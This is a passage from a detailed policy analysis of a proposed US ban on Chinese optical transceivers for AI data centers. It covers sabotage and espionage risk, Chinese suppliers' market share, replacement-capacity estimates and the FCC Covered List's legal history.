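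If swapping a module takes two minutes, a team of 20 technicians could replace 30,000 modules in about 50 hours of work. Finding 30,000 spares from other suppliers would be harder, because all other data center operators would want them during the same emergency.

A subtler attack would make a few modules fail at a time. Training jobs keep thousands of accelerators synchronized, so scattered failures can waste a lot of computing time. Operators already expect some failures and might mistake a modest increase for a bad batch of modules. Over 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta attributed 35 of 419 unexpected interruptions to network switches and cables.

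Beijing would have strong reasons not to use transceivers for sabotage in ordinary times. Cignal AI estimates that US hyperscalers account for more than 60 percent of Innolight's business. One proven case of sabotage would end that business and discredit every other Chinese supplier. Sabotage is most plausible in a war or a crisis close to one.

China could also do harm without tampering, by refusing to ship replacements. Tsukerman lists delayed shipments and withdrawn maintenance support among the risks. Fierce Network notes that extracting data through transceivers is not very easy, and two network equipment vendors it interviewed speculated that the US government may want to remove a chokepoint. Dependence on a rival's factories is a reasonable concern, but it is a different argument from the one Reuters's sources gave, and encryption or firmware checks would not reduce that dependence.

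### Whether anyone has found a malicious module

There appears to be no public case of a malicious Chinese transceiver. Picarsic and de La Bruyère do not mention one, and Schuman reports that analysts consider the concern valid but, for now, hypothetical. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily complains in *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026) that Washington has offered "no evidence", which is correct on the public record.

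Some reports of backdoors in Chinese fiber-optic equipment have limited bearing on transceivers. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers Pierre Kim and Alexandre Torres had found backdoor accounts in 29 models of equipment from the Chinese vendor C-Data. Those products were optical line terminals, which connect a broadband provider to as many as 1,024 customers. Unlike ordinary transceivers, they are complete network devices that accept remote logins.

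Large-scale data theft would create traffic, and hyperscalers watch their networks closely, so years of use without a publicly reported incident is fairly good evidence that it is not happening on a large scale. The same record is almost no evidence against a dormant kill switch, because a module containing one would create no suspicious traffic and would work normally until the switch was activated. US agencies may have classified information, though nothing in the press reports indicates that they do.

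### Acting before the evidence

Supporters of a ban argue that waiting for proof would be a mistake. Reuters reported that China hawks in the administration want to avoid a repeat of Huawei, whose equipment was already embedded in American networks when the government decided to remove it. Banning new models costs less than removing installed ones. The case for acting early is strongest for a kill switch, which might be triggered without warning.

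Cignal AI calls the comparison with Huawei spurious. Huawei's equipment had external management connections, whereas an operator manages a transceiver through the non-Chinese switch that holds it. The firm also says that American carriers installed only about $150 million of Huawei equipment in total, while every hyperscaler uses Chinese transceivers. Such wide use would make a ban more disruptive, but it also increases the damage a compromised supplier could do.

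Cignal AI's reasons don't support its conclusion that there is "no bona fide security risk", because they address espionage and remote control but barely cover sabotage. Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech makes a more careful claim in Schuman's article. He calls a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk from current Chinese products "thin", and thinks security chiefs would do better to spend their money on software supply chains and stolen identities.

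The ban's reported design also does not quite match the threat. If Chinese modules are dangerous, so are the millions already installed and the approved models that would stay on sale. Blocking firmware updates would keep security fixes out of existing modules, but allowing them would leave open the easiest way for a compelled supplier to add malicious code.

### Narrower measures

Flavio Villanustre, chief information security officer of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that the government should require testing and quality controls instead of a blanket ban. Independent laboratories could open samples, compare their chips with an approved design and check the firmware. This would make hidden hardware riskier to install, especially if the laboratories chose units at random from deliveries. The tests would be less reliable at finding a few dormant lines of code, unless the maker also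 handed over the source code and the laboratory could confirm that it matched the code running on the module.

Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security researcher, objects that import bans don't fix flaws that domestic products share. In *Please Connect to the Foreign Entity to Enhance Your User Experience*, a talk mostly about consumer electronics, he proposes bills of materials for hardware and firmware, which list every component in a product. Buyers of transceivers could learn from such a list whose signal processor and code they were getting, though it would not prove that the maker had told the truth.

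The industry is already working on firmware control. OIF (2026) launched a project on secure module management at its February meeting and released CMIS 5.4 after its May meeting. Signed firmware is only as trustworthy as the owner of the signing key, so the most useful version for this threat would have the buyer, or a supplier outside China, review the code and hold the key. The module would then refuse any update the buyer had not approved. Hyperscalers have enough purchasing power to demand this, but smaller buyers probably don't.

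Another option is to limit restrictions to the most sensitive sites. The Senate bill on federal purchases takes this approach for critical government systems. Lawfare suggests baseline security standards for data centers that house sensitive AI projects, covering building access, personnel screening and vetting of incoming hardware. Such standards could also require encryption on every link. The access controls would make it harder to place the nearby receiver that most of the hidden channels need.

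None of this fully protects against a kill switch. The most direct protection would be to cap the share of a data center's links that depend on Chinese suppliers and keep enough non-Chinese spares to restore those links. Innolight and Eoptolink would have to count as one source under the cap, because the Chinese government could give orders to both. Operators would also need other suppliers with modules to sell, but Cignal AI expects that manufacturers outside China would need years to replace the Chinese companies' output.

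## The Chinese suppliers and the American companies that buy from them

Two Chinese companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, hold more than 60 percent of the world market for transceivers that run at 800 gigabits per second or faster, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Component Powerhouse Faces Geopolitical Reckoning* (2026). Their biggest customers are American. The cost of a ban would depend mainly on how quickly those customers could get the same kind of transceivers from other suppliers.

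### Zhongji Innolight

Liu Sheng founded Innolight in Suzhou in 2008, after a doctorate at Georgia Tech and jobs at several American telecommunications and optics companies. The Wire China's *Company in the News* (2026) reports that Innolight tried and failed to list on Nasdaq in 2015, then took money in 2016 from CapitalG, an investment fund of Google's parent company. In 2017 it merged with Zhongji Equipment, a Shandong company that had started out in washing machine motors. Google's parent no longer owns a stake, but Google still buys from Innolight, as do Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba. Five customers account for 75 percent of its revenue.

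The AI boom has made Zhongji Innolight grow very quickly. Its revenue for all of 2025 was 38.24 billion yuan, according to the draft prospectus described in DealStreetAsia's *China's Zhongji Innolight moves closer to HK listing*. In the first half of 2026 alone, it was 41.78 billion yuan (about $6 billion), according to The Standard's *Zhongji Innolights H1 2026 net profit surges 24 times*. (The headline is wrong; profit rose by about 240 percent.) Transceivers brought in 99 percent of the first-half revenue.

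Innolight earns most of its revenue outside China. The foreign share was 87 percent in 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and 90 percent in 2025, according to The Wire China. It was 95 percent in the first half of 2026, calculated from The Standard's figures. The United States accounted for 61.7 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about 12 billion yuan.

Innolight has been moving production abroad for years, partly because of earlier US trade policy. LightCounting's *Chinese transceiver vendors dominated the market in 2023* (2024) notes that US customs duties forced many Chinese suppliers to manufacture elsewhere. Besides its Thai factory, Innolight plans a $700 million plant in Vietnam, and it sells to foreign customers through its subsidiary TeraHop. In July 2026 it raised HK$53.4 billion by listing in Hong Kong. It had earmarked 30 percent of the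 proceeds for new transceiver capacity around the world, according to Yicai Global's *China's Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong's Largest Listing*. That share is about $2 billion. Factories outside China protect the company against tariffs but would not protect it against a ban based on the maker's nationality.

Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) compares Innolight's role to that of Foxconn, the company that assembles iPhones. Innolight's skill is in assembling other companies' parts, which involves aligning tiny optical components, removing heat and keeping rejects low at huge volumes. It buys signal processors from Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. Coherent and Lumentum are therefore both its suppliers and its competitors.

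### Eoptolink, TFC and the smaller makers

Eoptolink has risen even faster. It was only the seventh-largest transceiver supplier in 2022, according to The Next Web's *Eoptolink files for Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $5bn*. In 2025 its revenue grew by 187 percent to 24.84 billion yuan, about $3.7 billion. Its customers include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, The Next Web reported in July 2026. Sales outside China made up 78 percent of its revenue in 2024, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The Next Web's *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres* gives a more recent figure of 96 percent.

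DIGITIMES's *Why China's AI optical-module dominance is Washington's next target* (2026) describes Innolight, Eoptolink and the component maker TFC Optical as symbols of China's rise in optical modules. It attributes that rise to low costs, fast volume production and tightly integrated supply chains.

Huagong Tech, the parent of the module maker HG Genuine, aims to ship 13 to 15 million AI modules in 2026. China Daily reports that customers have booked its entire output of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules through the fourth quarter, and that the company is expanding in Thailand, Vietnam, Hungary and South Korea. Accelink, Source Photonics and Cambridge Industries Group (CIG) are smaller in this market, though CIG also exports to North America.

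All of these companies depend on foreign chips to some extent. Caixin reports that Beijing wants Chinese companies to supply 45 percent of the country's most advanced laser chips by 2028, and that they lag much further behind in signal processors. A ban might encourage Chinese module makers to switch to domestic chips, but those chips aren't good enough yet.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

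In June 2026 the Pentagon added Innolight to its list of "Chinese military companies", kept under Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. A December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on China says that Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg had written to the armed services committees on October 7 about additions to the list. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Feinberg recommended eight companies, including Innolight and Eoptolink. Reuters's November story describes only Innolight as listed. Electronics360 reports that Innolight disputed the designation.

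Being on the list does not freeze a company's assets, block its imports, stop Google and Microsoft from buying its modules or affect FCC approval. The main penalty comes from a later law, Section 805 of the defense act for fiscal year 2024. Since June 30, 2026, that law has barred the Pentagon from signing contracts with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, it also bars the Pentagon from buying their products through a third party, with an exception for components. The law is narrower than Fierce Network's description, which says the list prevents government contractors from buying from listed companies.

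The 2027 rule could still affect cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell computing services to the Pentagon, and it is unclear how the rule would treat a service that runs on Innolight modules. A cautious company might keep those modules out of the data centers it uses for military work. The Foundation for American Innovation sees the list as a first step toward wider purchasing bans, and the FCC's draft would go much further than the list.

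### How large China's share is

Published estimates of China's share of the market run from 56 percent to about two-thirds, largely because they count different things.

Counterpoint Research says Chinese companies supply nearly two-thirds of the world's optical modules but collect about 60 percent of the revenue. The remaining units, roughly a third, bring in about 40 percent, so the average non-Chinese module sells for about a third more than the average Chinese one. That fits with *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion*, I-Connect007's summary of research by the Taiwanese firm TrendForce, which says American vendors have tended to concentrate on more expensive kinds of optics and leave standardized, high-volume modules to the Chinese.

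The 56 percent figure is also TrendForce's, but it measures manufacturing capacity instead of sales. In a note that I-Connect007 published, TrendForce estimates that Chinese module makers will have 56 percent of global contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Innolight, Eoptolink and CIG, the three that export most to North America, account for 46 percent. A company's share of capacity can easily differ from its share of sales by a few points, especially when companies have more orders than they can fill.

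Estimates of Innolight's own share also vary. Counterpoint puts it at about 27 percent of revenue for 2025, while Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) puts it at 34 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Much of the difference is probably due to timing, since Cignal AI's estimate for the first quarter of 2025 was 25 percent, which is consistent with a 2025 average of 27 percent. The two firms also disagree about second place, which Counterpoint gives to Coherent and Cignal AI gives to Eoptolink.

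For an AI data center, market share in the fastest modules is more relevant than any of these averages. The Chinese suppliers Innolight and Eoptolink alone have more than 60 percent of that market.

### Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics

Coherent is the largest American supplier, with about 17 percent of transceiver revenue by Counterpoint's estimate. It makes modules in Malaysia, but some of its capacity is in China, according to Cignal AI. Lumentum has about 6 percent. It manufactures outside China but only recently returned to the module business, by buying Cloud Light. Both companies are stronger in lasers than in finished modules.

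Applied Optoelectronics has factories in Texas, Taiwan and the Chinese city of Ningbo. It is often mentioned as a beneficiary of a ban, but it would have to grow 32-fold to take Innolight's place. Cignal AI puts the company's revenue from data center optics at $81 million in the first quarter of 2026, against $2.6 billion for Innolight.

A fourth American-listed company, Fabrinet, may matter more than Applied Optoelectronics. It builds modules in Thailand to other companies' designs, including Nvidia's. Cignal AI thinks contract manufacturers like it would gain the most from a ban, because assembly and testing capacity that customers have already approved is scarce. Lasers are also in short supply, but more laser capacity is on the way. Fabrinet has told investors that parts shortages are already keeping its shipments below demand.

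Cignal AI also doubts that the big American optics companies want to replace Innolight, because they already sell the most profitable parts of the module and would be taking on a lower-margin business. That may be changing. TrendForce reports that Coherent and Lumentum have shifted strategy as demand for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules surges, and that outsourcing to Southeast Asia is expanding as a result.

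This shift would create a problem if the FCC banned all foreign-produced transceivers, since such bans can catch companies with headquarters in the United States, as Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes. In that case:

- **Coherent** would need exemptions for new models from Malaysia. Its factories in China might not get them, even if the company did.
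- **Lumentum** would need exemptions for everything it makes abroad, despite having avoided China.
- **Applied Optoelectronics** could perhaps sell modules from Texas without one, but a US factory is not always enough. The test for a domestic end product usually also requires a minimum share of domestic components.
- **Fabrinet's customers** would need exemptions for the modules it builds in Thailand.

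Nearly all the replacement capacity would depend on exemptions, because the ban would otherwise cut off the companies expected to provide it.

### The market's reaction in August

Investors at first treated the news as bad for the Chinese suppliers and good for the Americans. The Next Web collected reports that Innolight's shares fell by as much as 14 percent, or 16 percent in some accounts, during trading on August 5, and Caixin describes a 13 percent sell-off. Innolight has traded in both Shenzhen and Hong Kong since July 30, which may partly explain why the figures differ. The headline of Li (2026), *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*, puts the loss at US$19.1 billion.

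Shares of Coherent, Lumentum and Marvell rose 8 to 10 percent. Coherent and Lumentum had been up 15 percent before the market opened. Applied Optoelectronics and Nokia also rose.

Marvell's gain is a little odd, because it sells signal processors to the Chinese module makers and could lose these large customers. The Next Web also found it strange that shares in such suppliers rose. But any module maker will need signal processors and lasers, so Marvell and Lumentum might lose those orders only temporarily. Lumentum could also charge more for its own modules during a shortage.

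Innolight and Eoptolink commented on whether the report was true, but not on whether the modules were safe. TFC said only that it was assessing the possible impact, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

### A worked example: replacing the Chinese modules

Suppose the world makes 60 million fast transceivers a year, close to Caixin's figure of 63 million for 2026, and non-Chinese makers supply a third of them, or 20 million. The American share of world demand is unknown. Innolight's 62 percent suggests it is around 60 percent, but the table also shows a lower and a higher share. The table assumes that a ban removes every Chinese module from the US market at once and that demand stays the same.

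| US share of world demand | US demand (modules a year) | Growth needed if non-Chinese makers send everything to the US | Growth needed if they keep selling a quarter of current output elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 million | 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 36 million | 80% | 105% |
| 70% | 42 million | 110% | 135% |

In the middle row, non-Chinese makers would have to roughly double their output, but the real increase would probably have to be larger. Analysts cited by Caixin think these makers could fill only 20 to 30 percent of demand if Chinese suppliers lost access, so they would have to raise output to between three and five times its current level. The example also treats all modules as interchangeable, but American AI companies mostly want the fastest ones, where the Chinese share is highest.

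The FCC controls what enters the United States, so the hyperscalers might ease the shortage by sending Chinese modules to their data centers in many other countries and saving non-Chinese modules for their American ones. This would help only to the extent that the foreign sites currently use non-Chinese modules.

### From 800 gigabits to 1.6 terabits

Because approved models would stay on sale under the reported ban, the gap would open gradually as buyers moved to newer ones.

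Analysts disagree about how fast that would happen. Irrational Analysis thinks the ban is "not a huge deal" because customers have already tested and accepted every variety of 1.6-terabit module. Cignal AI argues that revisions and cheaper versions of existing modules would certainly count as new. It expects many revisions of 1.6-terabit modules, which are still at an early stage, and another round of cost cutting on 800-gigabit modules.

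Cignal AI seems closer to the truth, given how the FCC treats changes to listed equipment. Manufacturers often change a module's parts when a chip is scarce or a cheaper laser becomes available. A Chinese supplier that could not make such changes could keep selling its 1.6-terabit module only as long as it could get exactly the same parts. But with plenty of warning, a supplier could apply for approval of several versions before the ban took effect.

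In the middle row of the table, non-Chinese makers would sell 15 million of their 20 million modules in the United States, and Chinese companies would supply the other 21 million modules bought there. Suppose new models make up 10 percent of those purchases in the first year after a ban, 50 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third.

- **First year:** 2.1 million modules are missing, and non-Chinese makers could cover them by raising output by about 10 percent.
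- **Second year:** 10.5 million are missing, which requires output about 50 percent above the original level.
- **Third year:** 18.9 million are missing, and output has to be nearly double the original level.

These percentages are invented. How much time the suppliers have depends on how quickly buyers switch to new models, and they would have far less if nearly every buyer wanted a revised 1.6-terabit module within a year. Buyers could slow the switch by ordering more of the old models, but a data center company that did so would be building slower or more expensive networks than it had planned.

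If the US instead banned only 3.2-terabit modules, the count would start later. Cignal AI expects Innolight to be a leading maker of these modules.

### What a shortage would cost

Counterpoint Research warns that a ban could raise prices and delay new clusters by several quarters. It says billions of dollars' worth of accelerators could sit idle without enough transceivers. Transceiver supply was tight even before news of the draft ban. In Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say*, Jimmy Yu of the research firm Dell'Oro Group says any disruption would push prices up sharply for all buyers, not only hyperscalers.

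One of two networking equipment vendors who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network said that a ban would "effectively halt" data center construction in the United States, because nobody makes transceivers there in volume. The information technology lobby has given a similar warning. Tom's Hardware notes that Microsoft alone is building 35 data centers in the country and plans 134 more. The vendor's forecast is hard to reconcile with a ban on new models only, since construction could continue with approved ones. It would be more plausible if the FCC also banned foreign parts.

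The vendor told Fierce Network that most lasers come through China, but Cignal AI says most high-end lasers are made elsewhere. Both could be right if the vendor meant cheaper lasers, or lasers that pass through China for packaging.

The vendors expect American-made modules to cost about 25 percent more, while their customers expect a premium of only 5 to 7 percent. For the cluster of 10,000 accelerators, a 25 percent premium would cost about as much as leaving the cluster idle for a month. If its roughly 43,000 transceivers cost $800 each, the premium would add $8.6 million. If each accelerator costs $50,000, including its share of the building and other equipment, and the owner writes this off over five years, each idle month would waste $8.3 million.

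On these assumptions, paying the premium costs about as much as a one-month delay, so a hyperscaler would pay it to avoid waiting two quarters. The Next Web claims that a delay of a few months costs far more than the components themselves. The transceivers in this example cost $34 million in total, about as much as four months of write-offs, so the claim holds only if the owner also counts lost income.

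An operator with too few modules could still run its cluster by connecting every accelerator but installing fewer links in the top layers of the network, as Meta did by choice. Training would run more slowly when distant groups of accelerators had to exchange data.

Smaller buyers could be worse off than the hyperscalers. The first vendor expects the largest companies to take most of the limited supply and leave broadband and wireless companies short, as happened with memory chips.

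### Whether compliance could take a decade

The Reuters story about the White House meeting, which AsiaOne carried, does not explain what the executives meant when they said compliance could take up to a decade.

The estimate is close to what the two vendors told Fierce Network. They thought a rushed effort would take two to three years, but moving the whole supply chain to the United States might take five to ten. US factories would need trained workers, most of whom are now in Southeast Asia, and nearby suppliers of hundreds of small parts. If compliance meant making everything in the United States, a decade would be a reasonable upper estimate.

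The ban Reuters described would not require that, so what matters is how fast exempt non-Chinese companies can expand in places like Malaysia and Thailand. Counterpoint thinks they cannot replace the Chinese suppliers' volume within 12 to 24 months, and Cignal AI says only that doing so would take years.

Recent growth suggests that module factories can expand quickly when customers pay for it. Eoptolink's revenue nearly tripled in 2025, and Innolight's nearly tripled in the year to the first half of 2026. Both companies had experienced workers and nearby suppliers, and some of the growth came from more expensive models. Even so, it seems unlikely that their competitors would need ten years just to build enough assembly lines.

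But demand is also growing. Science and Technology Daily cites a forecast by the French research firm Yole Group that the transceiver market will grow from $23 billion in 2025 to $112 billion within five years, or about 37 percent a year. Non-Chinese makers would have to grow faster than that to increase their market share. The table below shows how long they would need if US demand grows at the rate Yole forecasts and the number of units grows as fast as revenue.

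| Annual growth of non-Chinese output | Time to close the 80 percent gap in the worked example | Time to close a fourfold gap, the middle of Caixin's range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.6 years | 15.5 years |
| 70% | 2.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 100% | 1.6 years | 3.7 years |

A decade is possible if the competitors expand slowly, but three to seven years looks more likely if they get the money and parts to grow 70 percent a year. Both estimates assume that American buyers lose all Chinese modules, which the reported ban would not cause for some time.

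In March 2026 Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum, along with long-term commitments to buy their lasers and networking products and rights to future capacity, according to MarketWatch's *These 6 stocks could be major winners of an upcoming optics 'supercycle'*. That is twice what Innolight earmarked from its Hong Kong listing for new capacity. But not all of Nvidia's money will go into assembling modules, because some is for research and its purchases include lasers. Innolight's spending in Southeast Asia would not add to the permitted supply if the ban applied to devices according to who makes them.

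Investors would also want to know that the ban will last. Cignal AI argues that contract manufacturers will not commit to large new factories if the government might reverse the ban six months later. The vendors asked for subsidies or guaranteed demand. One pointed to the federal broadband program, whose officials asked manufacturers what they could realistically build before requiring American-made equipment.

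The hyperscalers want the government to drop the plan, so they have a reason to give a long estimate. Their worst case could still come true if China retaliated by withholding indium phosphide, because American suppliers need it for their lasers and new assembly lines would be of little use without it.

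## The Covered List and the bans on Huawei and other named companies

Reuters's sources said the FCC was drafting the transceiver ban, but the FCC can add transceivers to the Covered List only after a security agency or another qualified body finds them dangerous. The consequences of a listing have also grown. Huawei faced them one at a time over more than five years, while a company listed today would face most of them at once.

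### Who decides what goes on the list

Congress created the list in the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, which became law in March 2020. The Act requires the FCC to list communications equipment "if and only if" it meets two conditions.

The first test is a finding that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The FCC may rely on findings from only four sources:

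| Source of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| An interagency body with national security expertise | The December 2025 listing of foreign-made drones |
| The Commerce Department, under a 2019 executive order on foreign technology | The listing of equipment with built-in Kaspersky antivirus software |
| Congress, in Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 | The listings of Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera |
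| A national security agency: the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA or the FBI | The Pentagon's January 2026 decision to exempt some drones |

Under the second test, the equipment must be able to redirect traffic or expose users' data, allow someone to disrupt a network remotely, or "otherwise" pose an unacceptable risk. The last option nearly repeats the first test, so the second test excludes very little. The kill switch argument alone would probably be enough for a transceiver to meet it.

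The FCC must list equipment once it receives a finding, and it can't add any without one. In the proceeding that led to the July 2026 order, one commenter asked the FCC to add the Chinese chipmakers that Congress had already barred from federal purchases. The agency replied that it "lacks the authority" to add entries on its own initiative. The Pentagon's listing of Innolight as a military company probably isn't the kind of finding the Act requires.

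The FCC must also remove an entry if the responsible agency reverses its finding, unless another finding supports the entry. The administration could therefore end a transceiver ban as quickly as it imposed it, for example as part of a deal with China.

The FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau adds equipment to the list by publishing a short public notice, and the commissioners don't have to vote on it. For foreign-made routers, the finding is dated March 20, 2026, and the bureau published its notice on March 23. At that speed, officials could sign a finding on transceivers after Christmas and still meet the year-end timetable.

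This suggests that the "draft" in the press reports is a finding, a listing notice or both, and that officials outside the FCC make the main decision. The big buyers seem to understand this, since they took their case to the National Security Council and the White House science office. The FCC mostly has discretion over details. It interprets the wording of an entry, grants waivers and decides what happens to models it has already approved.

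### The FCC's independence

The same arrangement limits the effect here of the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on President Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member. The statute in that case allows a president to dismiss an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Communications Act has no such clause for FCC commissioners, so they can hardly claim more protection than FTC commissioners. Their independence rested mostly on custom. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, told senators in December 2025 that the agency was not formally independent because the act lacked this clause.

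Even a fully independent FCC would make little difference to the Covered List, because the findings behind it come mainly from agencies that answer to the president. A hostile majority of commissioners could not lawfully refuse to list the equipment, though it could interpret an entry narrowly or refuse to extend it to older models.

### From a subsidy rule to an import ban

At first, a listing had a much smaller effect. The 2019 Act bars telephone and internet companies from using FCC subsidies to buy or maintain listed equipment, starting 60 days after the listing. Anyone could still buy it with private money. The law firm Wiley pointed out in *Biden Signs Secure Equipment Act* (2021) that FCC rules did not stop the agency from approving new Huawei and ZTE devices, even while it was trying to remove the two companies from American networks.

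In June 2021, the FCC proposed to close this gap. Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese makers of security cameras, objected that the agency had no power to do so. Congress settled the question that November with the *Secure Equipment Act of 2021*. The law gave the FCC one year to adopt rules under which the agency would "no longer review or approve any application" for listed equipment.

The word "application" matters for transceivers because a company that uses the supplier's declaration, the likely route for a transceiver, doesn't apply to the FCC for anything. But the FCC's 2022 rules forbid both the declaration and certification, the stricter route, for listed equipment. They also require companies named on the list to use certification for everything they make.

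If a company argued that this goes beyond the 2021 Act, the FCC could instead rely on its general power to regulate radio-emitting devices in the public interest. The FCC cites four appeals court decisions from 2021 to 2024, all in cases brought by Chinese companies, to support the view that the public interest includes national security.

### Whether the laws reach a transceiver

That general power extends to devices that can emit enough radio energy to cause interference. The light in a transceiver doesn't count, but the fast electronics around it do. The FCC seems to assume it has this authority, since in July 2026 it asked whether applicants should have to disclose who made certain critical parts of their devices, and gave optical transceivers as an example.

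It is harder to say whether a data center transceiver is "communications equipment", which the 2019 Act defines as equipment "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", roughly meaning broadband. A transceiver in a phone company's network clearly fits that definition, but one that links two racks of accelerators in a private building may not, because it doesn't provide broadband to anyone.

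The FCC can reasonably answer that network operators use many of the same kinds of module, and that the list covers types of equipment, not individual units. The agency's regulations also define the term loosely, as any equipment that has electronic components and is used in broadband networks. The FCC has already listed robots and power inverters, which have less to do with broadband than transceivers do.

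Hikvision and Dahua tried a similar argument in court. According to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023), their lawyers told the federal appeals court in Washington that cameras aren't essential to broadband and so don't belong on the list. In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Florence Pan (2024) rejected the challenge without deciding that point. She held that by passing the 2021 Act, Congress had ratified the list as it then stood. Both companies were already on it, so they could no longer dispute their listing under the earlier law.

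That reasoning would not protect a transceiver entry, because the entry would come five years after Congress ratified the list. A supplier could raise the argument the court left open, provided it filed in time. The government argued in the Hikvision case that a company has 60 days from publication to file. The supplier would also have a somewhat better chance than Hikvision had, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024, after Pan's decision, that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

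The Act's first test concerns equipment "produced or provided by any entity" and the risk from what "such entity" makes. A challenger to a category ban could therefore also argue that the government has to assess particular producers rather than ban a whole type of product. The government would presumably reply that "any entity" can mean all entities.

Neither argument is hopeless, but judges are usually reluctant to overrule security agencies on what is dangerous. A lawsuit would also be slow. The court ruled on Hikvision's challenge 16 months after the FCC issued its rules, and the ban applied in the meantime.

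Hikvision did win on one point. The list covers its cameras only for certain uses, such as guarding "critical infrastructure", which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" 16 broad sectors of the economy. The court found that definition unjustifiably broad. The ruling didn't affect Huawei and ZTE, as Broadband Breakfast's *D.C. Circuit Says FCC Must Refine Definition of 'Critical Infrastructure'* (2024) noted, because their listings don't depend on use. The FCC adopted a narrower definition in July 2026, more than two years later.

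A transceiver entry limited to modules "for use in data centers" would invite the same kind of dispute, since a phone company's equipment room and a cloud company's server hall can look alike. The limit might not help suppliers much either. Hikvision can't get approval even for permitted uses until the full Commission accepts its plan for keeping its cameras from being used in prohibited ways.

### Huawei's new equipment

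In November 2019, the FCC barred carriers from spending certain subsidies on companies it considered a security threat. It formally designated Huawei and ZTE as such companies in June 2020 and put them on the first Covered List in March 2021.

The import ban followed on November 25, 2022, when the FCC stopped authorizing new telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023) describes them as China's two largest makers of such equipment. Carr, then a commissioner but not yet chairman, said this was the first time the FCC had voted to refuse authorizations on national security grounds, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Authorizations Banned for Telecom Equipment Deemed Risky to National Security*.

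The 2021 Act did not allow the FCC to withdraw earlier approvals in those same rules. Huawei could therefore keep selling models that already had approval, in principle until June 2026. But by 2022 the big American carriers had long avoided Huawei, so the ban disrupted few buyers. Innolight's largest customers, by contrast, are American.

### Removing what Huawei had already sold

A ban on new models left thousands of Huawei and ZTE devices in the networks of small, mostly rural carriers. The 2019 Act set up a program to pay carriers with up to 10 million customers for removing, replacing and destroying that equipment. The program soon ran short of money:

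- **December 2020:** Congress provided $1.9 billion.
- **Early 2022:** Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion. After reviewing the applications, the FCC put the justified cost at $4.98 billion, which left a gap of $3.08 billion.
- **July 2022:** The FCC gave first priority to carriers with up to 2 million customers, but could promise them only about 40 percent of their approved costs. A carrier with an approved cost of $10 million had to find $6 million elsewhere or wait.
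- **May 2024:** The FCC's chair at the time, Jessica Rosenworcel, told Congress that nearly 40 percent of recipients could not finish without more money.
- **December 2024:** Congress raised the program's limit to $4.98 billion and let the FCC borrow the difference.

The final limit is far higher than Congress first planned. A clause still in the Act requires the FCC to warn Congress if $1 billion is not enough. The total is also much higher than Cignal AI's estimate that American carriers had installed about $150 million of Huawei equipment. Labor, ZTE equipment and more expensive replacements explain part of the difference. Cignal AI specializes in optical networks, so it may also have counted only optical equipment.

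The late funding also delayed the work. Each carrier was supposed to finish within a year of its first payment. The Act lets the FCC extend that by six months for everyone if replacement equipment is scarce, and by up to six months for a carrier that is late through no fault of its own. Many carriers needed several extensions. The full funding arrived almost two and a half years after the FCC had divided up the first $1.9 billion, so much of the work could not begin on the original schedule.

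The program also pays nothing to large carriers and nothing for equipment from other listed companies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tougher rules, told the FCC that thousands of approved devices containing listed companies' parts are still installed across the country.

If the government wanted Chinese transceivers removed from data centers, the Huawei reimbursement program would not pay for it. The program was designed for small broadband providers, not cloud companies, and it covers only equipment bought before mid-2020.

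Listing transceivers could affect small carriers sooner than hyperscalers. The subsidy rule applies to all listed equipment, including models already approved. A rural carrier could lose the right to spend FCC subsidies on a Chinese module 60 days after the listing, while Microsoft could keep buying the same module with its own money. Carriers that accepted removal money also had to promise not to buy listed equipment with funds from any source.

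### Radio modules and older models

In October 2025, the FCC adopted an order that began to close what Carr called loopholes. Reuters' *US Tightens Restrictions on Chinese Telecom Gear* (2025) reports that the commissioners approved it 3–0.

It barred new devices that contain a listed company's modular transmitter, a ready-made radio unit (for Wi-Fi or cellular, for example) that manufacturers build into their products. An optical transceiver isn't a modular transmitter, despite the similar name, because it sends signals as light through a fiber.

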